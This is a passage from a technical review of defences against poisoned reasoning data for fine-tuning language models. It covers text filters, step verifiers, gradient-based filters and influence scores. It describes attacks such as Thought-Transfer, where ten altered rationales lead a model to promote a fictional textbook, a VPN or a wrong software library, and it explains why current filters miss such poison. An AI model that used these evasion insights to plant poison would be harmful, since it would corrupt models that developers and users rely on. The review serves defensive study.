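That paper suggests flagging unusually predictable text instead. This would probably have worked on the two tasks where the filter caught nothing, since the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned text and 233 for clean text on one, and 35 and 92 on the other. On the third task the medians were 20.7 and 24.7, too close to be much use. Reasoning datasets are likely to be harder still, because language models often wrote the clean rationales too. In *PoisonedParrot* (2025), neither direction worked, because any threshold that removed most of the poison also removed most of the clean examples.

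More elaborate detectors haven't done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for three detectors of anomalous text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. In most settings they caught no poison, and in the best one they missed more than half.

### Consistency raters

A consistency rater is a general language model instructed to score reasoning for consistency. Chaudhari and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the question, the rationale and the answer, and it returned a score from 1 (highly inconsistent) to 10 (highly consistent), with a one-sentence summary of any flaw. They instructed it to look for logical inconsistencies, breaks in the flow of reasoning and irrelevant tangents, but not to flag a line of thought that made sense to try, even if it wasn't the best route. Without such an exception, a rater is likely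 to reject the false starts common in ordinary rationales, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it flagged 43.9% of the clean examples in Foerster and colleagues' test.

To choose a cut-off, the developer scores some examples known to be clean and finds a value that flags an acceptable share of them. If the rater answers in whole numbers, there are only nine useful cut-offs, so the false positive rate can only be adjusted in steps. A developer who downloads a dataset from strangers may have no clean examples of the same kind, and would then have to read the lowest-scoring rationales to check whether the cut-off makes sense.

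### Step verifiers

A step verifier takes a question and a rationale split into steps, and some verifiers give each step a score between 0 and 1. The medical verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained, for example, compares the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign at the end of each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first wrong step, and counts the solution as correct if every step scores at least 0.5. That threshold is only a convention, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the one that works best for each model on a set of grade-school maths solutions with known errors. A developer could do the same, but a threshold chosen on school maths may not work well for medical rationales.

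Other verifiers write out a check of each step, then name the first wrong one or report that there is none. They have no numerical threshold, but they still differ in strictness. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that such verifiers tend to accept flawed solutions. When the model in the study missed an error, its written check often repeated the faulty step without recalculating it. The researchers could make the model stricter by adjusting its internal activations just before it assessed each step. It then caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, which is the same trade-off that a threshold controls.

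Most verifiers judge a step from the question and the steps so far. This causes problems with long rationales, where a step that looks wrong may be a detour that the model later corrects. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore also gave their verifier the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which it flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Someone screening a finished dataset already has the later steps, so supplying them takes little extra effort.

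### How often they find the first wrong step

The usual test is ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. Its score is also called F1, but unlike the F1 for claim checking, it is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and b is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, using 200 solutions that leading models wrote to recent competition problems, most of which require proofs.

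| Verifier | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-7B | Trained to check steps | 74.3 | not reported |
| GPRM-14B | Trained to check steps | 75.8 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained to check steps | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General model with a prompt | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini | General model with a prompt | 87.9 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model with a prompt | not reported | 52.5 |
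| GPT-5 | General model with a prompt | not reported | 69.7 |

The weak verifiers on Hard2Verify failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues also found that verifiers that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher. If so, general models should keep improving as judges, and verifiers trained on older models will fall behind. Zhou and colleagues make the same point, noting that recent general models already outperform much larger specialised verifiers. The best models of late 2026 would therefore probably do better than the results in the table.

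It also understates their value as filters, which only need to detect that a solution contains an error, not locate the step. When Pandit and colleagues scored whole solutions as correct or incorrect, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.5 and GPT-5 89.5.

But false positives remain a problem. On ProcessBench, GPRM-14B rejected 6.6% of the flawless grade-school solutions and 22.6% of the flawless olympiad ones. For o1-mini, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 8.3%. Newer models still misjudge advanced proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, almost always because it was too strict. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

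Zheng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier to check medical rationales. It found the first wrong step in 89.0% of altered rationales and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean ones, a strong result for a small model that doesn't search for evidence. On a combined measure of how well models recognise wrong and correct steps, it scored 86.6 out of 100, while the best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4. But the errors the verifier trained on came from the same procedure as the errors in the test, and an attacker's errors might look different.

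Verifiers' scores also depend on things other than correctness. *EST-PRM* (2026) reports that the scores of five public models changed when researchers edited maths solutions without affecting the correctness of any step. Two models were most sensitive to the position of a step and two others to extra steps. A threshold that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another with a different layout. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two verifiers correctly ignored changes in wording, but that one of them failed to penalise reasoning that didn't match the question. The poison that Foerster and colleagues tested has this same fault, as its rationale drifts to another problem.

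### A verifier trained on attacks

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, trained verifiers specifically to detect backdoors in reasoning. The verifiers' training data labelled each step as supported or unsupported by the question and earlier steps. The verifiers screen a deployed model's output, but a developer could also run them on fine-tuning data.

A verdict counted only if the verifier had also labelled every step correctly. On this measure, a four-billion-parameter verifier had F1 scores of 91.0 to 95.0 on three families of attack. A version trained on only one of those families still scored above 93 on the other two. The model generalised less well to new subject matter. When it was trained only on commonsense questions, its score on symbolic puzzles fell to 48.5.

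GPT-5.6-Terra, a general model given detailed instructions but no extra training, scored highest, at 99.6 to 99.9. It may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to generate attack rationales. Even so, the result suggests that a strong current model is an excellent judge when a poisoned rationale contains a step that doesn't follow.

Every attack in this test contained such a step, because Guo and colleagues define a reasoning backdoor that way. The results don't show how the verifiers would handle a slanted rationale in which every step is supported.

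### Ten altered rationales in a thousand

Thought-Transfer is an attack of that kind. Chaudhari and colleagues took s1K, a public set of 1,000 worked problems with long rationales, and altered the rationales of ten organic chemistry problems. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged. In one experiment, the altered rationales mentioned a fictional textbook, *The Organic Chemist*. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the whole set and asked the model 100 new questions about how to study organic chemistry.

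The poison has two versions. The cruder one adds a second line of thought after the original reasoning, with an abrupt change of topic. In the subtler one, a language model blends the added material into the original reasoning.

| Attacker's aim | Subject of the test questions | Success, cruder version | Success, subtler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional textbook | Organic chemistry | 78.7% | 79.0% |
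| Teach a false idea of aromaticity | Organic chemistry | 34.3% | 43.0% |
| Recommend a particular VPN service | Online privacy | not reported | 69.0% |
| Overstate the anonymity VPNs provide | Online privacy | not reported | 22.0% |

The chemistry figures are averages over three training runs that differed little. The false idea, that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, was presumably harder to teach because the model had already learned otherwise. The chemistry poison had no effect on the model's answers to 100 questions about other topics. In the privacy experiments, the altered examples were still chemistry problems, so a developer who inspected only the training data on privacy would have missed them.

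In a separate test on programming data, 200 altered rationales among 20,000 made the model import the wrong software library in 98% of its web-scraping programs. If an attacker published malicious code under that library's name, anyone who ran the programs could install it.

Fine-tuning on the set that promoted the VPN also raised the model's benchmark scores. Its accuracy before any fine-tuning was 78.0% on MATH-500 and 39.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Afterwards it was 88.2% and 51.0%. The gain comes from training on worked problems rather than from the poison, and Chaudhari and colleagues report that benchmark scores stayed about the same as they varied the amount of poison. Better benchmark scores are therefore no evidence to a developer that a dataset is clean.

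### What the filters would have removed

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and the Gemini rater on 100 poisoned and 100 clean rationales. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned rationales also flagged 18% of the clean ones, so the filter did no better than deleting examples at random.

At a false positive rate of 2%, the rater caught 4% of the poison, though the paper doesn't say for which version of the attack. At a false positive rate of 14%, it caught 41% of the cruder version and 18% of the subtler one.

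Those rates overstate the method's usefulness, because half of the test set was poisoned, compared with 1% of the real training set. Applied to 10 poisoned and 990 clean examples, they give the following expected numbers.

| Filter | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Poisoned left | Poisoned share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 178 | 8.5 | 1.04% |
| Rater, 2% false positives | 0.4 | 20 | 9.6 | 0.98% |
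| Rater, 14% false positives, cruder version | 4.1 | 139 | 5.9 | 0.69% |
| Rater, 14% false positives, subtler version | 1.8 | 139 | 8.2 | 0.95% |

In the last case, the developer discards about 139 clean examples but only about 2 poisoned ones, leaving 8 poisoned examples in the data. The team didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, but the attack would very probably still work because the poisoned share has hardly changed.

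Using the rater to choose examples for human review doesn't help much either. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the poisoned share of the data, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

For the subtler version, 1.3% of the flagged rationales are poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about 78 flagged rationales, each often thousands of tokens long, to find one poisoned example, compared with about 100 rationales if they read the dataset in random order.

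When 1% of the data is poisoned, the detection rate must be 99 times the false positive rate for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. A filter that catches half the poisoned examples would therefore need a false positive rate of about 0.5%, and few of the judges described above come near that. Guo and colleagues' four-billion-parameter verifier wrongly flagged 7.0% of clean rationales. At that rate, filtering this 1,000-example dataset would remove about 69 clean examples and catch at most 10 poisoned ones.

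### How far to trust the test

The rates are imprecise because the test used only 100 examples of each kind. The rater flagged 18 rationales with the subtler poison and 14 clean ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% false positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the test can't show whether the rater meets the 0.5% standard. The rater clearly beat guessing only on the cruder poison, where it flagged 41 poisoned rationales against 14 clean ones.

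A more serious weakness is that all the poisoned rationales concerned organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Chemistry rationales contain long strings of molecular notation, which could affect perplexity whether or not they are poisoned. A rater may also find crossword reasoning less orderly than chemistry. These differences could have made the judges look either better or worse than they are. Comparing each altered rationale with its original would have avoided the problem.

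The test also used only one rater and one instruction, and the choice of instruction can affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to mark every step instead of just naming the first wrong one. Chaudhari and colleagues asked their rater about consistency and relevance, but not whether the claims were true or whether the text promoted anything. A developer can't know the attacker's aim in advance, but could reasonably ask a rater to flag any product, company or book that the solution doesn't need.

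No one appears to have repeated the test with a stronger judge. GPT-5.6-Terra's results in the TraceGuard study suggest that a current model would catch much more of the cruder version, where the topic changes abruptly. How well it would do on the subtler version is harder to predict. Chaudhari and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the subtler rationales lower than clean ones when the added material was about online privacy, but had much more trouble when the material was about chemistry. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which covers a different kind of poison, describes a judge that is told in full how the attack works.

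### Reasoning that is coherent and biased

A better judge of coherence may not help much, because a rationale can be coherent and still serve an attacker. Suppose a chemistry rationale credits a principle to *The Organic Chemist*, applies it correctly and chooses the right reactant. The steps follow from one another, the text stays on the question, and honest rationales mention books too. Only the choice of book is poisoned, and it doesn't make any step wrong.

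The short typhoid rationale from the medical study would get past a coherence judge for a different reason. Its conclusion follows from its false premise. A perplexity filter probably wouldn't flag it, because it reads like ordinary medical prose. A step verifier could catch the false premise if it had learned the correct fever pattern in training. It would not catch the textbook recommendation unless it had learned to treat an unnecessary citation as an error.

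Judging examples one at a time also hides the clearest sign of this attack. Ten chemistry rationales that all cite the same unfamiliar textbook are suspicious, even though a single citation would not be. Counting the names that recur across the dataset might have exposed the fictional book, and searching for it, as a claim check does, would have shown that it doesn't exist. Both methods are less likely to work for the VPN service, because it is a real company that honest privacy advice might well mention, although it is odd to find it in chemistry problems.

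## Filtering examples by their gradients

The second defence that Xie and colleagues proposed examines how training on an example would change the model, rather than the example's text. A poisoned example is meant to teach the model something that the clean examples don't, so the change it causes might stand out even when its text reads well. This approach doesn't need a trusted source or a judge of the reasoning.

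Two gradient filters, GraCeFul and GradSentry, caught nearly all the poisoned examples in most of their developers' tests. Those tests used triggered backdoors in datasets of very short answers, and every poisoned answer ended with the same added phrase. Nobody appears to have tested a gradient filter on poisoned rationales, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over.

### The gradient of a single example

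Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. For each parameter, software calculates how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Normally the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A per-example gradient comes from one example, so it shows how a training step on that example alone would change the parameters.

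The list has one number per parameter, or about seven billion for Llama-2-7B, the model in most of the tests below. Both filters therefore use only the part that belongs to the output layer, the final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, a study of how to select training data, give a formula for this part. For supervised fine-tuning it amounts to

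G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ, summed over the target tokens t

Here hₜ is the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text before token t. The list pₜ contains the probability the model gave each token in its vocabulary, and eₜ has a 1 for the target token and a 0 for every other. Each term in the sum is therefore a table with one row per vocabulary token and one column per number in the hidden state.

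If the model gives the target token a probability of 0.9, the target's row of the gradient is −0.1 times the hidden state. At a probability of 0.01, it is −0.99 times the hidden state, almost ten times as large. Text that the model predicted poorly therefore produces a larger gradient than text it predicted well.

An example's gradient could stand out because it is large, points in an unusual direction, or spreads over many directions. Size is a poor guide because it depends on the length of the response. *LESS* (2024), an earlier paper on data selection, found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so selecting by raw gradients favours short examples. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that gradient size falls roughly in proportion to 1/log T for a response of T tokens. GraCeFul therefore uses the gradient's direction, and GradSentry uses its spread.

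Using only the output layer's gradients saves a lot of computing, because they can be calculated without working backwards through the whole model, but it loses information. Zhang and colleagues found that output-layer gradients and full gradients often rank individual examples differently, even though the batches they select train a model about equally well. That is good enough for choosing training data, where the batch matters more than any one example, but a poison filter has to be right about individual examples.

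### The older idea of outliers in activations

Gradient filters developed from methods that look for outliers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally from an input. Two early ones, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018. Both run the training examples through a model already trained on the suspect data. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations within a class vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and looks for a group that seems poisoned, often because it is unusually small.

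A later method, CUBE, applies the idea to text. It trains the model on the suspect data for one pass, then clusters the hidden states and discards the outliers. In the GradSentry tests, it caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples, but it also discarded about a third of the clean examples in one dataset, FreebaseQA. It also needs an extra training run before the real one, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

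### GraCeFul: drop the smaller cluster

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, replaced activations with gradients, which a developer can calculate before any training on the suspect data. Their method, GraCeFul, has five steps:

1. Calculate the output-layer gradient of each training example.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, some smooth and some rapidly varying. (JPEG compression uses the same transform.)
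3. Keep only the smoothest eighth of the patterns in each direction, or 1/64 of the table.
4. Compress the result to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
5. Sort the examples into two clusters by the angle between their gradients, and discard the smaller cluster.

The method is based on the idea that a backdoor is simple to learn. A backdoor maps every question containing the trigger to the same behaviour, whereas clean examples map many questions to many answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that models learn the backdoor mapping faster than the clean one, and that it shows up mostly in smooth, low-frequency patterns.

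It isn't obvious why the transform should help here. Neighbouring rows in this table belong to tokens that may be unrelated, unlike neighbouring pixels in an image, so "smooth" has no clear meaning. The transform may do little more than compress the gradient. Wu and colleagues compared several clustering methods and several layers of the model, but they report no results without the transform.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets, WebQA, FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, with three kinds of trigger and 10% of the examples poisoned. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 98.4% to 100% of the poisoned examples in three of the datasets and 87% to 89% in WebQA. Judging by the F1 scores, it flagged almost no clean examples. Attack success rates were between 82% and 99% without a defence. After filtering, they were zero in every case, even though about 40 of the 340 poisoned WebQA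 examples remained in the training data. The attack success rates are lower bounds, because an attack counted as a success only when the model's response matched the expected text exactly.

GraCeFul's clustering step always splits the dataset into two clusters and discards the smaller one, so it removes examples even when none are poisoned. In later tests on clean datasets, it discarded 48% of WebQA and 22% of CoQA. If most of a dataset is poisoned, the smaller cluster holds the clean examples, so GraCeFul discards those instead.

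GraCeFul also needs many examples. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. They divided WebQA among ten such organisations. When each ran GraCeFul on its own share of about 340 examples, the detection rate fell to between 47% and 79%, and attack success rates were between 22% and 92%. The paper's own version, in which the organisations compare summaries of their clusters, caught 92% to 100% of the poison. The need for many examples matters for rationales because reasoning datasets, such as the one in the Thought-Transfer experiments, are often small.

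Counting repeated phrases would be a much simpler way to catch the poison in these tests, and would take seconds without needing a model. Each attack added the same phrase, an invitation to click a link for more information, to the end of an otherwise correct answer. In a poisoned set of 5,000 examples, 500 answers would end with identical words. The shared phrase also contributes similar terms to each poisoned gradient, which probably explains why those gradients cluster so tightly.

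### GradSentry: one score per example

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately instead of clustering them. It starts from the same output-layer gradient but skips the cosine transform and keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns. It then applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent directions and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. The gradient is concentrated if one direction dominates and spread out if many have similar strength.

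The score uses the 16 largest singular values. Dividing each by their total gives 16 shares, p₁ to p₁₆, that add up to 1. The score is their normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16, summed over j = 1 to 16

H is 0 when the gradient lies entirely in one direction and 1 when it is spread equally over all 16. GradSentry flags examples with high scores. The researchers' explanation is that a clean example mostly strengthens directions the model already uses for the task, while a poisoned example has to both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the malicious output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

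To set the threshold, the software fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. If the curve has two peaks, the software puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it defaults to 0.7. The best threshold in hindsight varied by dataset and model. It was about 0.75 to 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral.

The tests used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets, again with 10% of the examples poisoned. The four triggers were rare words, an unrelated sentence, words placed in two parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the input in the style of the Bible. GradSentry caught all the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. The attack success rate ranged from 50% to 99.5% without a defence and was zero in every case after filtering. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

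False positives were rare except in WebQA, where the filter detected every poisoned example but had an F1 score of about 71%. This means about 44% of the examples it flagged were clean. It removed roughly 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones, a false positive rate of about 9%.

| Dataset | Average clean answer | Poison caught | Share of flagged examples that were clean (calculated) | Clean examples flagged when nothing was poisoned |
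|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 5.2 tokens | 100% | 42–46% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 4.8 tokens | 100% | under 1% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 5.0 tokens | 100% | under 1% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 5.6 tokens | 100% | about 5% | 0.6% |

The last column matters in practice because most developers who run such a filter will have clean data. GradSentry kept 97.2% of the clean examples on average, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul and 73.4% for CUBE. It also caught all the poison in tests with poisoned shares from 1% to 90%. An adaptive attack that diluted the poison with ordinary text didn't lower the detection rate. However, that attack kept the added phrase, and the researchers say an attacker who directly minimised the score might do better.

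### How much of the score is answer length?

These results may have a simpler explanation, based on the formula for the gradient. Neither GraCeFul nor GradSentry discusses it, and the calculation below is an inference from their formulas, not a published finding.

The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per target token, and each term has only one direction, because every row in it is a multiple of the same hidden state. (Mathematicians call such a table rank one.) A sum of three such terms has at most three directions, so at most three of the 16 singular values can differ from zero. Entropy is highest when those three are equal, which gives

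H ≤ log 3 / log 16 = 0.40

A three-token answer can't score above 0.40, whatever it contains. This limit still holds when the table is cut to an eighth of its rows and columns, because cutting can't add directions.

| Target tokens | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 16 or more | 1.00 |

An answer needs at least seven tokens to cross the fallback threshold of 0.7, and more in practice because real singular values are never exactly equal. The clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens, so most of them would pass the filter even if they were false or malicious.

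The attacks added a phrase of five words, a comma and a web address. That is at least seven tokens, even if the address counts as one, so a typical poisoned answer has at least 12 tokens and can score up to 0.90. GradSentry may therefore be detecting, at least partly, that the poisoned answers are more than twice as long as the clean ones.

This argument assumes that the loss covers only the answer. If it also covered the prompt, which averages between 73 and 467 tokens in these datasets, every example would have more than enough terms to reach a score of 1. Neither paper states which tokens the loss covers, but the results for CoQA suggest that it covers only the answer. CoQA has the longest prompts, so if the loss covered them, the added phrase would contribute only a few per cent of the terms. Yet GradSentry separated clean and poisoned CoQA examples almost perfectly.

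Zhao, Xu and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by calculating the score from other matrices in the model, using FreebaseQA. In the model's last layer, some matrices affect only the prediction for the position they are processing. If the loss covers only the answer, their gradients also have one term per answer token, so answer length limits their scores in the same way. But the key and value matrices in that layer process the prompt so that later tokens can draw on it. Their gradients therefore include terms from the prompt, and a short answer doesn't limit their scores. The same is true of nearly all the matrices in earlier layers.

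| Matrix | Does answer length limit the score? | F1 with the automatic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Yes | 99.8% |
| Last layer, query and attention output | Yes | 98.9% |
| Last layer, three feed-forward matrices | Yes | 99.2–99.5% |
| Last layer, value | No | 92.4% |
| Last layer, key | No | 19.4% |
| Middle layer, all seven matrices | No | 18.2–19.4% |

A filter would get an F1 score of 18.2% by flagging every example. The limit on length explains why the key matrix fails when the query matrix in the same layer works almost perfectly. The researchers' explanation, that backdoors show up best close to the model's output, does not account for this difference. The limit on length also fits the poor results for the added LoRA matrices, whose best F1 score was 27%. These matrices had a rank of four, so their gradients had at most four directions for any answer.

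Length probably doesn't fully explain the results. The value matrix did fairly well without the limit. With the best possible threshold, one of the middle-layer matrices also reached 95.4%, so its scores differed between clean and poisoned examples. That difference could still come from the extra tokens or from the backdoor itself.

Response length could also explain the WebQA false positives. The training prompt for WebQA asks for a list of all relevant answers, so a question with several answers would have a long response. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt, but its trivia questions may more often have a single answer. If this explanation is right, nearly all the clean WebQA examples that GradSentry flagged should have responses of at least seven tokens.

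Neither paper reports a control for length. One control would measure how well token count alone separates clean from poisoned answers. Another would add a harmless phrase, as long as the inserted poison, to some clean answers and count how many the filter flags. If it flags most of them, the high detection rates are weak evidence that the filter would catch other kinds of poison.

### What happens when the examples contain rationales

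If examples included rationales, the difference in length that helps GradSentry would mostly disappear. Above 16 tokens, length no longer limits the score, so clean and poisoned examples can both score anything from 0 to 1. Both kinds of example in the medical study had short rationales, but even these probably average more than 16 tokens. Foerster and colleagues note that rationales in reasoning datasets often run from 4,096 to 20,000 tokens.

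Good rationales might even look poisoned. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of gradients, which is e raised to the entropy of their singular values. GradSentry's score uses the same kind of entropy, but they found high values in good data. When they sorted one instruction dataset by a standard measure of quality, the average effective rank for one type of attention matrix was 165 in the best examples and 12.5 in the worst. For reasoning data it was higher still, at 263 for rationales on grade-school maths problems and 510 for those on difficult ones.

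These numbers don't translate directly into GradSentry scores, because Li and colleagues used attention matrices instead of the output layer, and all the singular values instead of the top 16. They also didn't match the examples by length, so their measure may partly reflect longer responses. Still, a filter that treats a widely spread gradient as a sign of poison could easily discard the most useful rationales in a dataset.

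A long rationale also dilutes the poison's effect on the gradient. If an attacker adds a 30-token book recommendation to a 4,096-token rationale, only 0.7% of the terms in the gradient come from the recommendation. Those terms may contribute more than their share, because an unfamiliar book title is surprising and surprising tokens produce larger terms. But a long clean rationale contains many surprising tokens too, such as names, numbers and changes of approach.

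A developer could calculate a separate gradient for each step of the rationale, so that one odd passage isn't averaged away, but a rationale with 50 steps would then have 50 chances of a false positive. Nobody appears to have tested this on poisoned data.

### Why a false claim can have an ordinary gradient

Even without dilution, false reasoning may not produce an unusual gradient. For example, the correct sentence "typhoid presents as continued fever" and the poisoned version "typhoid presents as remittent fever" differ by one word. If the preceding text is the same, the hidden state and the model's predictions are identical until that word. If each fever pattern is a single token, the only difference at that point is which row of the table receives the −1 for the target. After that word, the gradients differ slightly because the context has changed.

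The model may well give the false word a lower probability than the true one. If it gave "continued" a probability of 0.6 and "remittent" 0.1, the term for the false word would be about two and a half times as large as the term for the true one. But a true claim that the model hadn't learned would also produce a large term. Developers fine-tune models largely to add information they lack, so a filter that removes claims the model gives a low probability will remove much of what makes the dataset useful.

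A persuasive rationale also makes the falsehood less surprising to the model. The false premise in the short typhoid rationale may be surprising, but the wrong answer that follows may produce an ordinary or even small gradient. Perplexity filters have a similar weakness, because perplexity and the error term in the gradient depend on the same token probabilities.

Gradient direction could still reveal poisoned examples if they have something in common. Examples from a triggered backdoor with a fixed output share a phrase, but the false fever rationales share only a topic. GraCeFul might have detected them anyway, because Xie and colleagues left fever out of the correct examples, so a small cluster of fever questions would have contained mostly poison. In an ordinary medical dataset, that cluster would also contain correct fever examples, and the filter would discard them along with the poisoned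 ones.

The closest published evidence comes from a different kind of training, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at problems. In one of the *LESSER* experiments, coin flips determined the rewards for half the problems. *LESSER* then selected problems whose gradients resembled those of a small set of maths competition questions. Of the problems selected with output-layer gradients, 29.7% had corrupted rewards, compared with 27.3% for full gradients and about 50% expected from random selection.

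So gradients can help to separate useful from useless training signals in reasoning tasks, at least when there is a trusted set to compare them with. This comparison is similar to an influence score, which estimates how much a training example changed the model's behaviour on a chosen prompt. But a set of false rationales pushes the model in a consistent direction, unlike random rewards. Even with random rewards, nearly three in ten of the selected problems were corrupted.

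### Watching the model during training

GraCeFul and GradSentry calculate every gradient before training starts. Xie and colleagues suggested looking for anomalies *during* training, which could reveal more because a developer would also see how quickly the model learns each example. If backdoors are easier to learn than ordinary tasks, the model's loss on poisoned examples should fall sooner. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (intellisec, 2026) uses a signal of this kind. It adds up the model's uncertainty about each example over several passes through the data and uses the total to choose a clean subset for training. The researchers designed the method for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Applying it to rationales would require a way to combine the uncertainty over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and false medical claims may be no easier to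 learn than true ones.

Checking whole training steps takes less computation than tracking each example, but it makes poisoned examples harder to detect. *PoTS* (2025) describes a way for an auditor to check that a model's trainer hasn't inserted a backdoor, by comparing each update with the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In most of the models studied, it detected attacks once about 10% of the examples in a step were poisoned. Thought-Transfer's ten altered rationales in 1,000 would rarely reach that level. With 16 examples per step, most steps would contain no poisoned examples, and nearly all the others would contain only one, or 6%.

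Defenders can also inspect the model after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes an audit that gives a model the same unlabelled prompts before and after fine-tuning and compares its hidden states. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into simpler features, helps remove changes that concern only style. The audit perfectly separated clean models from models with 1% of their training data contaminated, and raised no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. The harmful behaviour didn't appear in the models' responses until contamination exceeded 7.5%.

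If this also worked for false reasoning, it would be a valuable warning, because the text filters did badly when about one example in a hundred was poisoned. But fine-tuning on honest medical rationales also changes what a model represents about medicine, and an audit of hidden states would have to distinguish that change from learning false medicine. The developer would also learn only that something in the dataset was wrong, and would still have to find the poisoned examples.

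## Tracing bad behaviour back to training examples

If a fine-tuned model gives wrong answers about fever, its developer can use influence scores to estimate how much each training example contributed to one of those answers. The developer can score the whole dataset, remove or inspect the highest-ranked examples, and retrain the model.

GraCeFul and GradSentry look for gradients that are unusual within the dataset. Influence methods instead compare each example's gradient with the gradient of a chosen prompt and response, so they can give a poisoned example a high score even if it looks ordinary. But they require the developer to already have an instance of the bad behaviour or a trusted set of questions and answers.

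Nobody appears to have tested influence methods on poisoned rationales in fine-tuning data. In the closest tests, these methods usually rank poisoned examples well above average, but they rank many clean examples alongside them.

### The question and the formula

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for all 1,425 examples in the medical study would take as many training runs, and random differences between runs could easily hide the effect of a single example.

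Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard formula:

influence = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of the training example, and g_test is the gradient of the test prompt paired with a particular response. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks g_train in directions where the training loss curves steeply. One example can't move the parameters far in those directions because that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

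A negative result means that giving the example more weight would make the test response more likely. Many papers drop the minus sign so that a positive score means this instead. The scores below follow that convention.

For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 49 quintillion entries. Methods such as DataInf and EK-FAC therefore approximate it. TracIn leaves it out and compares the gradients directly at several checkpoints:

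score = Σ ηₖ (g_train · g_test), summed over the checkpoints k

The learning rate ηₖ sets the size of the training steps at that checkpoint. A step on the training example moves the parameters against g_train, which lowers the test loss by roughly ηₖ times the dot product of the two gradients. LESS, the data-selection method, adapts TracIn to fine-tuning. It compresses the gradients and compares only their directions, which reduces the bias towards short responses.

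### An example with two parameters

Imagine a model with only two parameters. The test example is a typhoid question with its correct answer, and its gradient is (2, 1). A correct training example has the gradient (1, 2) and a poisoned one has (−3, 1). The dot products are

correct example: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4

poisoned example: 2 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −5

With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the correct example lowers the test loss by about 0.04, and a step on the poisoned example raises it by about 0.05.

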